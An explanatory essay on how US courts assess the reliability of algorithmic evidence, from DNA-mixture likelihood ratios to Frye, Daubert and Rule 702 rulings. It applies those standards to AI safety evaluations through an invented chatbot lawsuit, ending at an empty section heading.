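# How courts judge the reliability of algorithmic evidence, and what that implies for AI evaluations

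## How DNA-mixture software and AI evaluations each produce a number

Algorithmic evidence is information that a computer program produces and someone offers in court as proof of a fact. Much of it is routine, such as the time stamp on an email or the log of an electronic door lock. But some programs run ambiguous data through a statistical model to calculate a number for how strongly the data favour one account of events over another. Courts have been considering evidence from one family of these programs for about two decades. They use a technique called probabilistic genotyping to interpret DNA samples containing material from several people.

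Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the scientific manual for American judges, divides the courts' treatment of DNA evidence since the 1980s into six phases and places DNA-mixture software in the sixth, which is still in progress. By November 2024, 89 laboratory systems were using one such program, STRmix, in daily casework, according to the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office's brief in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). In March 2026, Judge Bove wrote for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) that a competing program, TrueAllele, was reliable enough for a federal trial. The program's output in that case was 11.5 trillion.

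An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. It also produces a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot answers instead of refusing. Developers publish these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and a party to a lawsuit can commission its own tests.

Lawyers distinguish between the admissibility and the weight of evidence, including numbers produced by software. Admissibility is whether the judge lets the jury hear the evidence. For expert evidence in US federal courts, that depends on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Weight is how much the jury or judge then believes the evidence. Both depend on how the software produces the number, especially on how much of it comes from the data and how much from choices people made beforehand.

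### What a DNA mixture looks like

A forensic DNA test usually reads fewer than two dozen spots on the genome, called loci (singular locus). At each of these loci, a short piece of DNA repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats differs between people. Each variant is called an allele and is named for its repeat count, so allele 11 has eleven repeats. A person inherits one allele per locus from each parent, and the pair is that person's genotype at the locus, such as 11,13, or 15,15 if both parents passed on the same allele.

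The laboratory makes millions of copies of these loci, and an instrument plots them as peaks on a chart. The position of a peak identifies the allele, and its height is roughly proportional to the amount of DNA. One person's DNA gives one or two peaks per locus, so three or more peaks at several loci point to a mixture. NIST, the US standards institute, which published a review of the field in December 2024, compares the analyst's task to separating several overlapping fingerprints.

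Small samples make the task harder. Copying a handful of DNA molecules is partly a matter of luck, so an allele that is in the sample may yield no visible peak, which is called dropout. Drop-in is a stray allele that no contributor explains. Laboratories estimate how often it happens by running blank samples and counting the unexplained peaks, as *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* describes. Copying also sometimes produces fragments that are one repeat too short or too long. Analysts call the result stutter, and a stutter peak can look exactly like a real allele from someone who left very little DNA. Contributors may also share alleles, so a tall peak at 15 could come from one person with two copies, two people with one copy each, or one person who left more material.

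### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Analysts long handled these problems with thresholds, counting a peak as an allele only if it was above a fixed height. A common statistic in the United States, the combined probability of inclusion, then gave the chance that a random person's alleles would all be among those counted. This method discards the information in the peak heights and cannot account for dropout.

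Probabilistic genotyping replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) shows how TrueAllele does this at one locus. (Mark Perlin founded the company that sells the program.) The measured data have peaks about 600 units high at alleles 7 and 14, and about 300 units high at alleles 10 and 12. One candidate explanation the program generates is that a person with genotype 7,14 left two thirds of the DNA and a person with genotype 10,12 left the rest. The program computes the peak heights this explanation predicts and scores how closely they match the measured heights. This explanation matches well, but one with genotypes 7,10 and 12,15 would match badly and score low.

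There are too many combinations of genotypes, proportions and other variables to try them all, so the program samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends most of its time among the more probable combinations. It outputs the possible genotypes for each contributor, with a probability for each. For the person who left less DNA, 98 percent of the probability fell on genotype 10,12.

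The analysis has not used the suspect's profile up to this point. Genotype 10,12 has a probability of about 2.7 percent in the population, and the peak data raise it to 98 percent. If the suspect has that genotype, the strength of the match is the second figure divided by the first, which Perlin and colleagues report as 37. The threshold method gave only 4 for the same peaks because it spread its probability over ten allele pairs, including several that the peak heights make implausible. A stricter version of the threshold method discarded the locus.

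The result is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another. (Bayes' theorem makes this equivalent to the before-and-after comparison just described.) Usually one hypothesis is that the suspect contributed to the mixture and the other is that an unknown, unrelated person did so instead. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, who include developers of STRmix and of the program EuroForMix, give a general form:

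$$LR = \frac{\sum_j w_j \Pr(S_j \mid H_1)}{\sum_j w_j \Pr(S_j \mid H_2)}$$

Each $S_j$ is one possible set of genotypes for the contributors. The weight $w_j$ is the probability of the observed peaks if that set is the true one. The remaining factor is the probability of the set under the hypothesis, before considering the peaks. If the hypothesis includes the suspect, this factor is zero for any set that omits the suspect's genotype. In all other cases, it comes from allele frequencies in the population.

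Each generation of methods sets the weight differently. Binary methods set it to 0 or 1, so a set of genotypes is either possible or impossible. Semi-continuous programs calculate it from probabilities of dropout and drop-in but do not model peak heights directly. Continuous programs, such as TrueAllele, STRmix and EuroForMix, also model the heights, but they do not all use the same model. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, STRmix assumes a log-normal distribution of heights and EuroForMix assumes a gamma distribution.

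Such differences usually matter little, but not always. Gill and colleagues describe a test mixture for which EuroForMix gave a ratio between about a thousand and a million for a person who had not contributed to it, while STRmix gave a ratio of about zero. That person's profile was artificial, built from alleles in the mixture, and real cases would rarely include a profile like it.

### One locus by hand

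A simple case, with invented figures, needs no software. A swab shows peaks at 11, 13 and 15. The victim has genotype 15,15 and the suspect has 11,13. Assume that exactly two people contributed, that the victim was one of them, that no alleles dropped out or in, and that peak heights carry no information.

If the suspect was the other contributor, the victim accounts for 15 and the suspect for 11 and 13. Their alleles match the peaks exactly, so the probability of seeing these peaks is 1. If an unknown person was the other contributor, that person must have genotype 11,13. If allele 11 has a frequency of 0.1 in the population and allele 13 a frequency of 0.2, the probability of that genotype is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The factor of 2 is there because the person could get 11 from the mother and 13 from the father, or the other way round. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25.

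A ratio of 25 at one locus is modest, since one person in 25 would fit. But loci on different chromosomes are close to independent, and independent ratios multiply, so nine loci with a ratio of 25 each give 25⁹, or about 3.8 trillion.

Multiplication also magnifies the effect of the assumptions. Suppose the analyst cannot assume that the victim contributed, perhaps because the swab came from an object rather than the victim's body. The analyst now compares the suspect plus an unknown person with two unknown people. Let allele 15 have a frequency of 0.3. If the suspect contributed, the unknown person must carry at least one 15 and nothing outside the three alleles, which has a probability of 0.27. The probability that two unknown people produce exactly these three alleles is 0.0432, so the ratio falls to 6.25.

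An analyst could instead keep the victim as a contributor and make the alternative source the suspect's full brother. The brother inherited the same two alleles as the suspect with probability 1/4, exactly one of them with probability 1/2 and neither with probability 1/4. Summed over these three cases, his probability of having genotype 11,13 is 0.335, so the ratio is about 3.

| Assumption about the same three peaks | Ratio at one locus | Ratio over nine such loci |
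|---|---|---|
| Victim contributed; the alternative is an unrelated person | 25 | 3.8 trillion |
| Victim not assumed; the alternative is two unrelated people | 6.25 | 15 million |
| Victim contributed; the alternative is the suspect's brother | 3 | 19,000 |

Real cases quickly become too complex for this arithmetic. *A crime case involving a mixture of three individuals*, a case report, calculates a ratio of 4.937 for one marker by hand, again assuming no dropout or drop-in. It then switches to software because the hand calculation becomes impractical once alleles can go missing.

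### When an allele is missing

Dropout requires a different kind of assumption, because someone has to supply its probability. Suppose a trace comes from only one person and, at one locus, shows a single peak at allele 11, which again has a frequency of 0.1. The suspect has genotype 11,13. Either the suspect left the trace and allele 13 dropped out, or someone else left it.

Let $d$ be the probability that any one allele drops out. If the suspect is the source, allele 11 must have survived and allele 13 must have vanished, which has probability $(1-d)d$. If a random person is the source, there are two ways to get a lone peak at 11. The person may have genotype 11,11 (probability 0.01) and at least one copy survived, which happens with probability $1-d^2$. Or the person may have one 11 and some other allele (probability 0.18), and the other allele dropped out. So

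$$LR = \frac{d(1-d)}{0.01\,(1-d^2) + 0.18\,d(1-d)}$$

The same peak on the chart gives a ratio of about 2.6 with a dropout probability of 0.05 and about 4.2 with a probability of 0.2. Raising the dropout probability makes the missing 13 less surprising, which favors the hypothesis that the suspect was the source. At a dropout probability of zero, the ratio is zero and the suspect is excluded. The ratio passes 1, above which the evidence supports the suspect being the source, at a dropout probability of only about 0.012.

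This calculation follows the structure in *Lab Retriever* (Inman, Rudin and colleagues, 2015), which describes a free semi-continuous program of the same name. The program also halves the $d^2$ term, because both copies of an allele drop out together somewhat less often than independence would predict. In the example, this moves the larger ratio from 4.2 to 4.1 and leaves the smaller one at 2.6. The value of $d$, which the user enters, matters far more. Inman and colleagues supply a spreadsheet that estimates it from average peak heights, and they suggest running the calculation over a range of values to see what changes.

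### What the analyst still chooses

Continuous programs estimate more of these quantities from the data, but they still depend on human choices, which NIST lists. The program's designers fix its statistical model. The analyst may set the height below which a peak does not count, normally decides how many people contributed, sometimes marks certain peaks as artefacts, and picks the two hypotheses. The laboratory selects the population database and the size of a correction for distant shared ancestry. TrueAllele uses no height threshold, but its operators still enter the number of contributors, set parameters for how degraded the DNA is, and decide how many times to run the program, according to Bove.

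NIST reproduces an example from a 2020 textbook by the forensic scientists Jo-Anne Bright and Michael Coble that shows how much the likelihood ratio can vary for a single two-person mixture, using only two loci. The ratio is 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim contributed. Without that assumption, simple multiplication of allele frequencies gives 2,895, and a 1 percent correction for shared ancestry reduces this to 1,144. If the alternative source is an untested brother of the suspect, the ratio is 8. All four ratios are calculated correctly, but they compare different hypotheses or rest on different assumptions.

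Exercises with working laboratories show the same thing on a larger scale. Gill and colleagues discuss one in which participants ran the semi-continuous program LRmix on the same mixture and reported ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion. Their review attributes the spread mainly to human decisions, such as which dropout probability to enter, and adds that three pairs of poorly separated peaks widened it. In a later exercise with STRmix, 176 responses on one sample gave ratios with 29 or 30 digits, all within a factor of about 13. On a different sample in the same exercise, nine of 173 responses wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few, and the rest gave ratios from about 20,000 to about 4 million. So the spread depends heavily on the sample and on how much the analyst has to decide.

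The number also depends on the version of the program. In *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, a sworn statement supporting his own product, Perlin says that his company changed how TrueAllele calculates the ratio in February 2014, and that the earlier method could understate the result about tenfold. The part that infers genotypes stayed the same.

NIST concludes that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample, and it prefers to say that experts assign a ratio rather than measure one. The ratio is not arbitrary, because it follows strictly from premises that other people can examine, but it is incomplete if reported without them.

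### What a likelihood ratio tells a jury

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the peaks are under each hypothesis. A ratio of 25 means the peaks are 25 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, not that the odds are 25 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. A jury wants to know how probable a hypothesis is given the peaks. NIST repeats a standard example of the difference: a cow almost certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not almost certainly a cow. When someone confuses the two probabilities, statisticians call it transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

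To get from one to the other takes a starting point, namely how plausible the hypothesis was before the DNA result. The rule is simple:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times LR$$

Suppose the other evidence leaves the suspect as one of 1,001 people who could equally well have left the trace. The odds that the suspect left it are then 1 to 1,000. A ratio of 25 raises them to 25 to 1,000, a probability of about 2.4 percent. A ratio of 3.8 trillion raises them to 3.8 billion to 1, and the confusion then makes little practical difference, provided the assumptions behind the ratio hold. It matters most when ratios are modest, and those tend to come from the poorest samples.

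Courts also misstate what a likelihood ratio means. In State v. Price, a 2022 appeal decision quoted in the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office's brief, the judges recounted an expert's finding that it was "approximately 57.4 quadrillion times more likely" that DNA on a gun magazine belonged to the defendant than to an unknown person. A correct statement would be that the DNA results are that many times more probable if the defendant contributed DNA than if an unknown person did.

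Correctly identifying the source of DNA doesn't show how it got there, because people shed DNA constantly and carry other people's DNA from one surface to another. NIST points out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can give similar ratios, though they may mean very different things in a case. Gill and colleagues warn that using a ratio about whose DNA is present to answer a question about what that person did can lead to miscarriages of justice.

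### The parts of an AI evaluation

A safety evaluation of a chatbot goes through similar stages. The evaluator assembles a set of prompts and sends them to a particular version of a model under particular settings. A scorer, which may be a person or another AI model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The evaluator then summarizes those decisions as a number, and someone bases a claim on it. Unlike a DNA analyst, who starts with a trace left by a crime, the evaluator creates the data by choosing what to ask.

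The wording of the prompts can change the result even when the request stays the same. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared five models on harmful requests in five forms. Its central finding is that testing only one standard wording per request understates how much a model's safety varies with phrasing.

The model version and settings determine what is being tested. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The settings include the system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before the user's message, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, so the number of runs per prompt is also part of the method.

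The next step is scoring the answers. In the study of prompt wordings, the scorer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, run at temperature 0. It labeled each answer for whether it refused the request and whether it gave content that would be useful for causing the harm. To check these labels, the researchers had GPT-4o, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, score 250 of the answers again. One scorer marked 21 of the 250 as unsafe and the other marked 19, and the two agreed on 95.2 percent of the answers.

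The scorers marked similar numbers of answers as unsafe, 21 and 19, but disagreed on 12 answers, for an agreement rate of 95.2 percent. These figures imply that only 14 answers were marked unsafe by both scorers, and 26 by at least one. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.67. Agreement between the scorer and human raters was higher, with a kappa of 0.86.

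Human and AI scorers can also produce different totals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares how people and GPT-4o scored the same 300 answers. The people marked 136 as unsafe (45 percent), and GPT-4o marked 150 (50 percent). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI scorers are fairly good at recognising explicit harms such as violence but generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It also reports that different scorers reached contrasting verdicts on the same input.

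The usual summary figure is a harm rate, the share of answers that are harmful under a stated way of prompting and scoring. Evaluators must choose which answers to count in the total, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone what they chose. In the data from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, GPT-4o sorted one small model's answers to Swahili prompts into 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The harm rate is 41 percent if the total includes the invalid answers and 59 percent if it excludes them.

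The last step, from the figure to a claim about the chatbot, is usually the largest. A harm rate describes the answers that the evaluator collected, but a claim that the chatbot is safe or dangerous also covers untested conversations, with users who phrase things differently and possibly with a later version of the model. Anyone who bases such a claim on the harm rate has to supply the assumptions that connect the two, much as a juror has to supply the prior odds that a likelihood ratio leaves out.

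### The chatbot case

The following lawsuit is invented. It serves as a common example for the legal rules.

A chatbot gives a user a harmful answer. The user is injured as a result and sues the developer. The parties disagree about how prone the chatbot was to giving harmful answers, and each offers an AI evaluation as evidence.

Before the chatbot's release, the developer tested it on 520 prompts, and the scorer flagged none of the responses as harmful. The claimant's side replayed 1,000 recorded conversations through the chatbot and collected its new answers. The scorer flagged 14 of those answers as harmful.

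Each side used a different AI model as the scorer. The developer also updated the chatbot after its own evaluation and before the injury.

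## The legal test of reliability: Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

Before a jury hears either side's evaluation in the chatbot case, the other side can object that it is unreliable, and a federal judge must then rule on the objection. Lawyers use the word "reliable" differently from scientists. In a footnote to *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that scientists usually distinguish validity (whether a principle supports what it is supposed to show) from reliability (whether applying it gives consistent results). The Court was concerned with "evidentiary reliability", meaning trustworthiness. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high gives consistent results, but a court would not call it a reliable way to find someone's weight.

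A party has to show that its expert's opinion is reliable, which is a lower bar than showing that it is correct. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules made this point in a 2000 note, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). Two experts can therefore contradict each other and both testify, as long as each used a sound method.

Authenticity is a separate matter. Nick Dellefave, a litigator who has written about AI evidence, explains that under Rule 901 a party must offer enough evidence to show that an item is what the party claims it is. The claimant's file of 1,000 chatbot answers is authentic if those answers came from the developer's chatbot. An authentic file could still prove little, for instance if the scorer often mistook harmless answers for harmful ones. Even if the judge finds the evaluation reliable and admits it, the jury can give it little or no weight.

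### From Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American judges left the question of reliability largely to scientists. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a ruling that kept out lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in the scientific community. Federal and state courts widely adopted this test, as the National Academies recount in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for American judges. When the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, Rule 702 let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would help the jury. The rule did not mention general acceptance, and lawyers argued for nearly two decades about whether *Frye* still applied.

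The Supreme Court settled the argument in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), unanimously rejecting general acceptance as the only test under Rule 702. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when taken during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a fresh analysis of existing epidemiological data. The trial judge had excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept these methods for determining causation.

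In Daubert, the Supreme Court made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who may admit expert testimony only after finding it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable. The Court listed five considerations, now known as the Daubert factors: whether anyone has tested the method or could test it, whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. No factor is decisive, and judges may consider others, such as whether the expert accounted for obvious alternative explanations.

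Under Frye, the National Academies observe, a judge could essentially count how many scientists accepted a method. Daubert greatly changed the judge's role by requiring judges to understand the science well enough to assess it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that his colleagues were asking judges to become "amateur scientists".

Frye and Daubert can also lead to different rulings. A court applying Frye may exclude a new method with good test results because few scientists have had time to form a view of it, and may admit an old method that everyone uses even though nobody has measured its error rate. Most AI evaluations are new, so their sponsors will generally do better under Daubert, provided they have good test results.

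The Bendectin plaintiffs still lost when their case returned to the appeals court in 1995. The judges excluded the experts again, partly because they had done their research on whether the drug causes birth defects solely for the litigation. Such research is not automatically inadmissible, but the court wanted an objective source, such as a journal article or a professional association's policy, to show that at least a recognized minority of scientists worked in the same way. The experts had offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability. The same appeals court later corrected a trial judge for putting too much weight on whether research was done for litigation. The rules committee's note of 2000 quotes the appeals court's observation that some disciplines exist mainly to serve the courts.

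### An expert's word is not enough

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to focus on methods, not conclusions. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), it accepted that the two are hard to separate. The plaintiff had small cell lung cancer and blamed his exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited research in which infant mice exposed to PCBs developed cancer, but the cancer was of a different kind, and the effect had not been shown in adult mice or any other species. They also cited four studies of people. Two found no statistically significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and the fourth found a link among people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens.

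These studies did not support the conclusion, although reviewing published studies is a respectable method. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is too great an "analytical gap" between it and the data. Only the expert's own say-so then connects them, which lawyers call *ipse dixit* ("he himself said it"). Justice Stevens dissented on this point because he thought the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, when scientists may legitimately draw a conclusion from all of them together. His objection has force wherever the evidence consists of many imperfect studies, as it often does for AI systems, but an expert who combines them still has to explain how together they support the conclusion.

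*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who do not claim to be scientists. A tire had failed, and the plaintiffs' expert, Carlson, examined it by sight and touch. As the U.S. Supreme Court described his theory, a defect caused this kind of failure unless the tire showed at least two of four physical signs of abuse. Carlson had chosen the four signs himself, no other tire expert supported the test, and he discounted signs on this tire that pointed to wrong inflation. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony.

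The justices said that judges could use any of the Daubert factors that suited the field, or none. Even a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff might have to show that others in the trade would accept the way he prepares. In every case, the Court required experts to show the same intellectual rigor in court as in their ordinary work. So a safety tester who concluded from long experience that a chatbot was dangerous would face the same screening as a statistician who counted its answers.

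### What Rule 702 now requires

Rule 702 now contains most of this case law. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The proponent, meaning the party that offers the testimony, must then show that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
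- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion stays within what those methods support when the expert applies them reliably to this particular case.

The judge has to make these findings only if the other side objects. A 2019 case shows how an expert can fail at (b). A plaintiff with mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, blamed fibers that their father had brought home on his work clothes from a railroad job. Two experts supported this claim, but neither had any information about how much asbestos the father had encountered at work. A federal appeals court upheld judgment for the railroad.

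Requirements (b) to (d) date from 2000, and the current wording from December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) is an insider's account of the latest change, as Capra has been the rules committee's reporter since 1996. Capra writes that many judges had treated (b) and (d) as matters of weight, and let the expert testify whenever a jury could reasonably find the data sufficient. But these are conditions of admissibility, so the judge must personally find that the data are probably sufficient. A judge who doubts that they are must exclude the testimony, even if a reasonable jury might accept the data.

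Capra traces the confusion partly to the Daubert opinion itself, saying there is "language in Daubert for everyone". Lenient judges quoted its remark that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. Strict judges relied on a footnote that required proof by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The committee eventually wrote that standard into the rule. The standard was not new, although many lawyers who commented on the draft thought it was. Some complained that it would overturn a presumption that expert testimony is reliable, but there had never been such a presumption.

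The other change concerns experts who claim too much. Capra had proposed an explicit ban on overstatement, and he gave the committee a digest in which about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases contained an overstatement by a forensic expert. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and some committee members feared endless disputes over words like "definitely". As a compromise, the committee reworded (d), which had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method and now requires that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application. In its note, the committee warned forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective, and told judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

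The rewording would matter when an AI evaluation finds no failures. Suppose an expert competently ran 520 prompts, found no harmful answers, and then testified that the chatbot cannot give one. The test might be sound, but the opinion goes beyond what the results support, and (d) gives the judge grounds to exclude it.

The committee also rejected a separate rule for forensic experts that would have required empirical studies showing that a method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use. Members thought it overlapped with Rule 702 and could not decide what counted as "forensic". Capra had numbered this draft 707, but the committee later used that number for a proposal on machine output offered without an expert.

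### Are weak data a matter for the judge or the jury?

Disagreement over weak data continued after the 2023 amendment. In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*, for example, the dispute was about the data an expert had entered into a computer program. Lee Ann Sommerville lived near a West Virginia plant that emitted ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. She was not ill, but she sued for the cost of medical monitoring. Her expert, Ranajit Sahu, used AERMOD, a program that models how pollution spreads through the air, to estimate how much of the gas had reached local residents between 1984 and 2019.

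The trial judge excluded Sahu because of his inputs to AERMOD, not the model itself. For 1984, Sahu had used emissions figures that Union Carbide had told regulators were "drastically overstated". He had applied on-site wind readings from 1985 and 1986 to the whole period. He had also not validated the company's self-reported data.

In August 2025, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, reversed the ruling. The majority wrote that Sahu had given reasons for each choice and that the trial judge had simply preferred the reasons of the company's expert. Sahu had explained, for example, that the plant had supplied no other wind readings and that he did not expect much variation. The majority found nothing in Rule 702 that requires experts to validate data. It also quoted an earlier case, which said that questions about the "factual underpinnings" of an opinion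 affect its weight, not its admissibility.

Chief Judge Diaz dissented, arguing that an expert who builds a model has to develop its inputs, so choosing them is part of the method that a judge must examine. He wrote in a footnote, "garbage in, garbage out." Sahu's model estimated that exposure half a mile from the plant was 100 times greater in 1984 than in other years, and Sahu had not explained why.

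In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Union Carbide asked the Supreme Court to take the case, claiming that the federal appeals courts were split. It said the First and Fourth Circuits always leave challenges to an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five others do so only after the judge has found that basis sufficient. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which regularly files briefs urging courts to exclude weak expert evidence, traced the "factual underpinnings" sentence to rulings from the 1970s and 1980s, before Daubert. It added that the courts that first issued those rulings had since abandoned them.

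In *Brief in Opposition to Petition for Certiorari*, Sommerville (2026) replied that there was no real split. She argued that both circuits exclude experts who lack support in the record, but leave a dispute over inputs to the jury once the expert has given cogent reasons for choosing them. She also pointed out that the trial judge had demanded "excruciating attention to detail", a standard that appears nowhere in Rule 702. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville* (2026) shows that the justices denied the petition on May 26, 2026, with Justice Alito not taking part. A denial leaves the appeals court's judgment in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

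Diaz has the stronger general argument. Rule 702(b) makes sufficient data a condition of admissibility, and the rules committee had called rulings that treat sufficiency as a matter of weight "an incorrect application" of the rule. But the majority conceded much of this in a footnote, which said judges may still exclude an opinion that lacks support or leaves too great an analytical gap, but not merely because they disagree with the expert's choice of data. The remaining dispute is about when a judge has gone beyond checking the data and is choosing between two experts, and the text of the rule does not settle that.

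Most software evidence can run into this problem, because a sound program can be given unsound inputs. An analyst can run a well-tested DNA program with the wrong number of contributors. An AI evaluator can score every answer correctly but use prompts that no real user would write. Diaz would treat the choice of prompts as part of the method, which the judge must examine. The majority would usually let an evaluator who gives reasons for that choice defend it before the jury.

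### Why opposite rulings can both stand

Joiner established abuse of discretion as the standard for reviewing a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert. Appeals courts check for themselves that the judge applied the right legal framework, but they overturn the result only if it was clearly wrong, not because they would have ruled differently. An appeals court can therefore uphold two trial judges who reached opposite conclusions about the same expert and method.

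The Fourth Circuit's reversal shows that this deference has limits. A judge can also lose it by skipping the analysis. *Alicia A. Cohen v. Ronald A. Cohen* (Judge Matey, 2025) involved a woman who accused her father of childhood sexual abuse that she said she had forgotten and later remembered. Each side had a memory expert. The trial judge spent less than half an hour on the two experts and put them "on the same level", reasoning that if one could testify that repressed memories are not real, the other could answer that sometimes they are. The jury awarded the daughter $1.5 million.

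The appeals court vacated the judgment. Matey wrote that the trial judge must examine each expert even when both sides have one. The appeals court then did so itself and found that the daughter's expert lacked "good grounds", a standard that requires adequate support but not the best available method. The expert had testified that recovered memories are as accurate as continuous ones, relying on two studies almost thirty years old. One had seventeen participants. In the other, only twelve women reported a period of forgetting, and the study's author had called the statistics preliminary.

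### New Jersey reopens the question of fingerprints

Rule 702 governs only the federal courts. States set their own tests, and some still use Frye. New Jersey used Frye in criminal cases until 2023, when its Supreme Court adopted the Daubert factors in *State v. Olenowski*. The court left its earlier Frye rulings in place, except where the scientific reliability underlying the evidence had changed.

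A fingerprint case soon tested that exception. Someone had burgled a restaurant in Moorestown twice in three days. Police lifted five prints, and an examiner matched them to French Lee. Nothing else linked Lee to the burglaries. Before trial, his lawyer cited two national scientific reviews, from 2009 and 2016, that criticized fingerprint comparison as subjective and not always repeatable. The 2016 review described two studies of examiners' accuracy, and the lawyer gave their error rates as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. The trial judge admitted the evidence without a hearing, reasoning that New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for more than a century and that numerous federal courts had found the method reliable.

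In June, Chief Justice Rabner (2026) wrote for a unanimous court in *State v. French G. Lee* that this was not enough. Lee had raised legitimate questions that no published New Jersey decision had examined in depth. The court ordered a full hearing on whether the evidence meets the Olenowski test and, if it does, what limits should apply. Pease, Strauss and Goff (2026), in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, report that a retired appeals judge, Carmen Messano, will preside. (Their law firm represented the Innocence Project, which filed a brief in the case.) Lee's conviction remains in place for now, but Rabner wrote that it cannot stand if the court finds the evidence unreliable.

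Fingerprint evidence may well pass the test. Rabner noted that the 2016 review itself considered the method fundamentally valid, though with more false matches than many jurors would expect. But the court refused to treat fingerprint evidence as reliable just because courts had long admitted it, since earlier judges may never have examined it closely. A federal judge in New Jersey, however, can still rely on a 2004 appeals ruling that upheld the use of fingerprint evidence.

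### What the manual tells judges to ask about AI

The 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* has a new chapter on AI, which applies the existing rules and proposes no special test. Dellefave, who summarizes the part on judges as gatekeepers, does not expect a landmark ruling on AI like those that settled the matter for DNA analysis. Each AI application has its own algorithm and training data, so judges will have to assess each one in context.

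A judge should first ask whether the parties have tested the sensors, the algorithm, the training data or the system as a whole. The judge should then ask whether the testers measured error rates on the local population to which the system will be applied, a national population or an idealized laboratory database. Peer review counts for less if the reviewers could not see the code, the model's parameters and the training data. Judges should also ask whether the system was built for the purpose at hand. The chapter's example is software that identifies offenders who would benefit from alternatives to prison, which is probably unsuitable for deciding sentences. Finally, judges should ask which factors the system relies on, and whether any stand in for race or another suspect category.

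Under Rule 403, a court can exclude even a relevant AI result if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the result's value as evidence. Dellefave notes that jurors tend to assume that computer output is true.

These questions mainly concern AI that produces evidence. In the chatbot case, one AI system, the scorer, measures another, the chatbot. A judge who asks what the parties have tested should get a separate answer for each, because the developer may have tested its chatbot thoroughly without anyone having tested the scorer that produced the zero.

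### What each side must show in the chatbot case

The developer wants the jury to conclude that the version of the chatbot in use when the user was injured seldom gave harmful answers. Its evidence is that one scorer flagged none of an earlier version's answers to 520 prompts. The developer could ask its expert to testify only to that narrower result. This testimony would be easier to prove reliable, but it might fail Rule 702(a) because it might not help the jury decide anything in dispute. If the expert makes the broader claim, the developer must show that the 520 prompts are a sufficient basis for it, that the scorer correctly identifies harmful answers, and that the result still holds after the update.

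The claimant wants the jury to conclude that the chatbot gave harmful answers in ordinary use at a rate of roughly 14 per 1,000 conversations. To support that, the claimant must show that the recorded conversations resemble ordinary use, that the 14 flagged answers were harmful, and that the version tested behaves like the one that injured the user. Because the claimant's side ran its evaluation for the lawsuit, it should expect the judge to ask for an outside source, such as a published protocol, showing that other evaluators work the same way.

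Neither side has to prove that its figure is correct. The judge must examine each evaluation separately and could admit both, one or neither.

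## Testing and error rates

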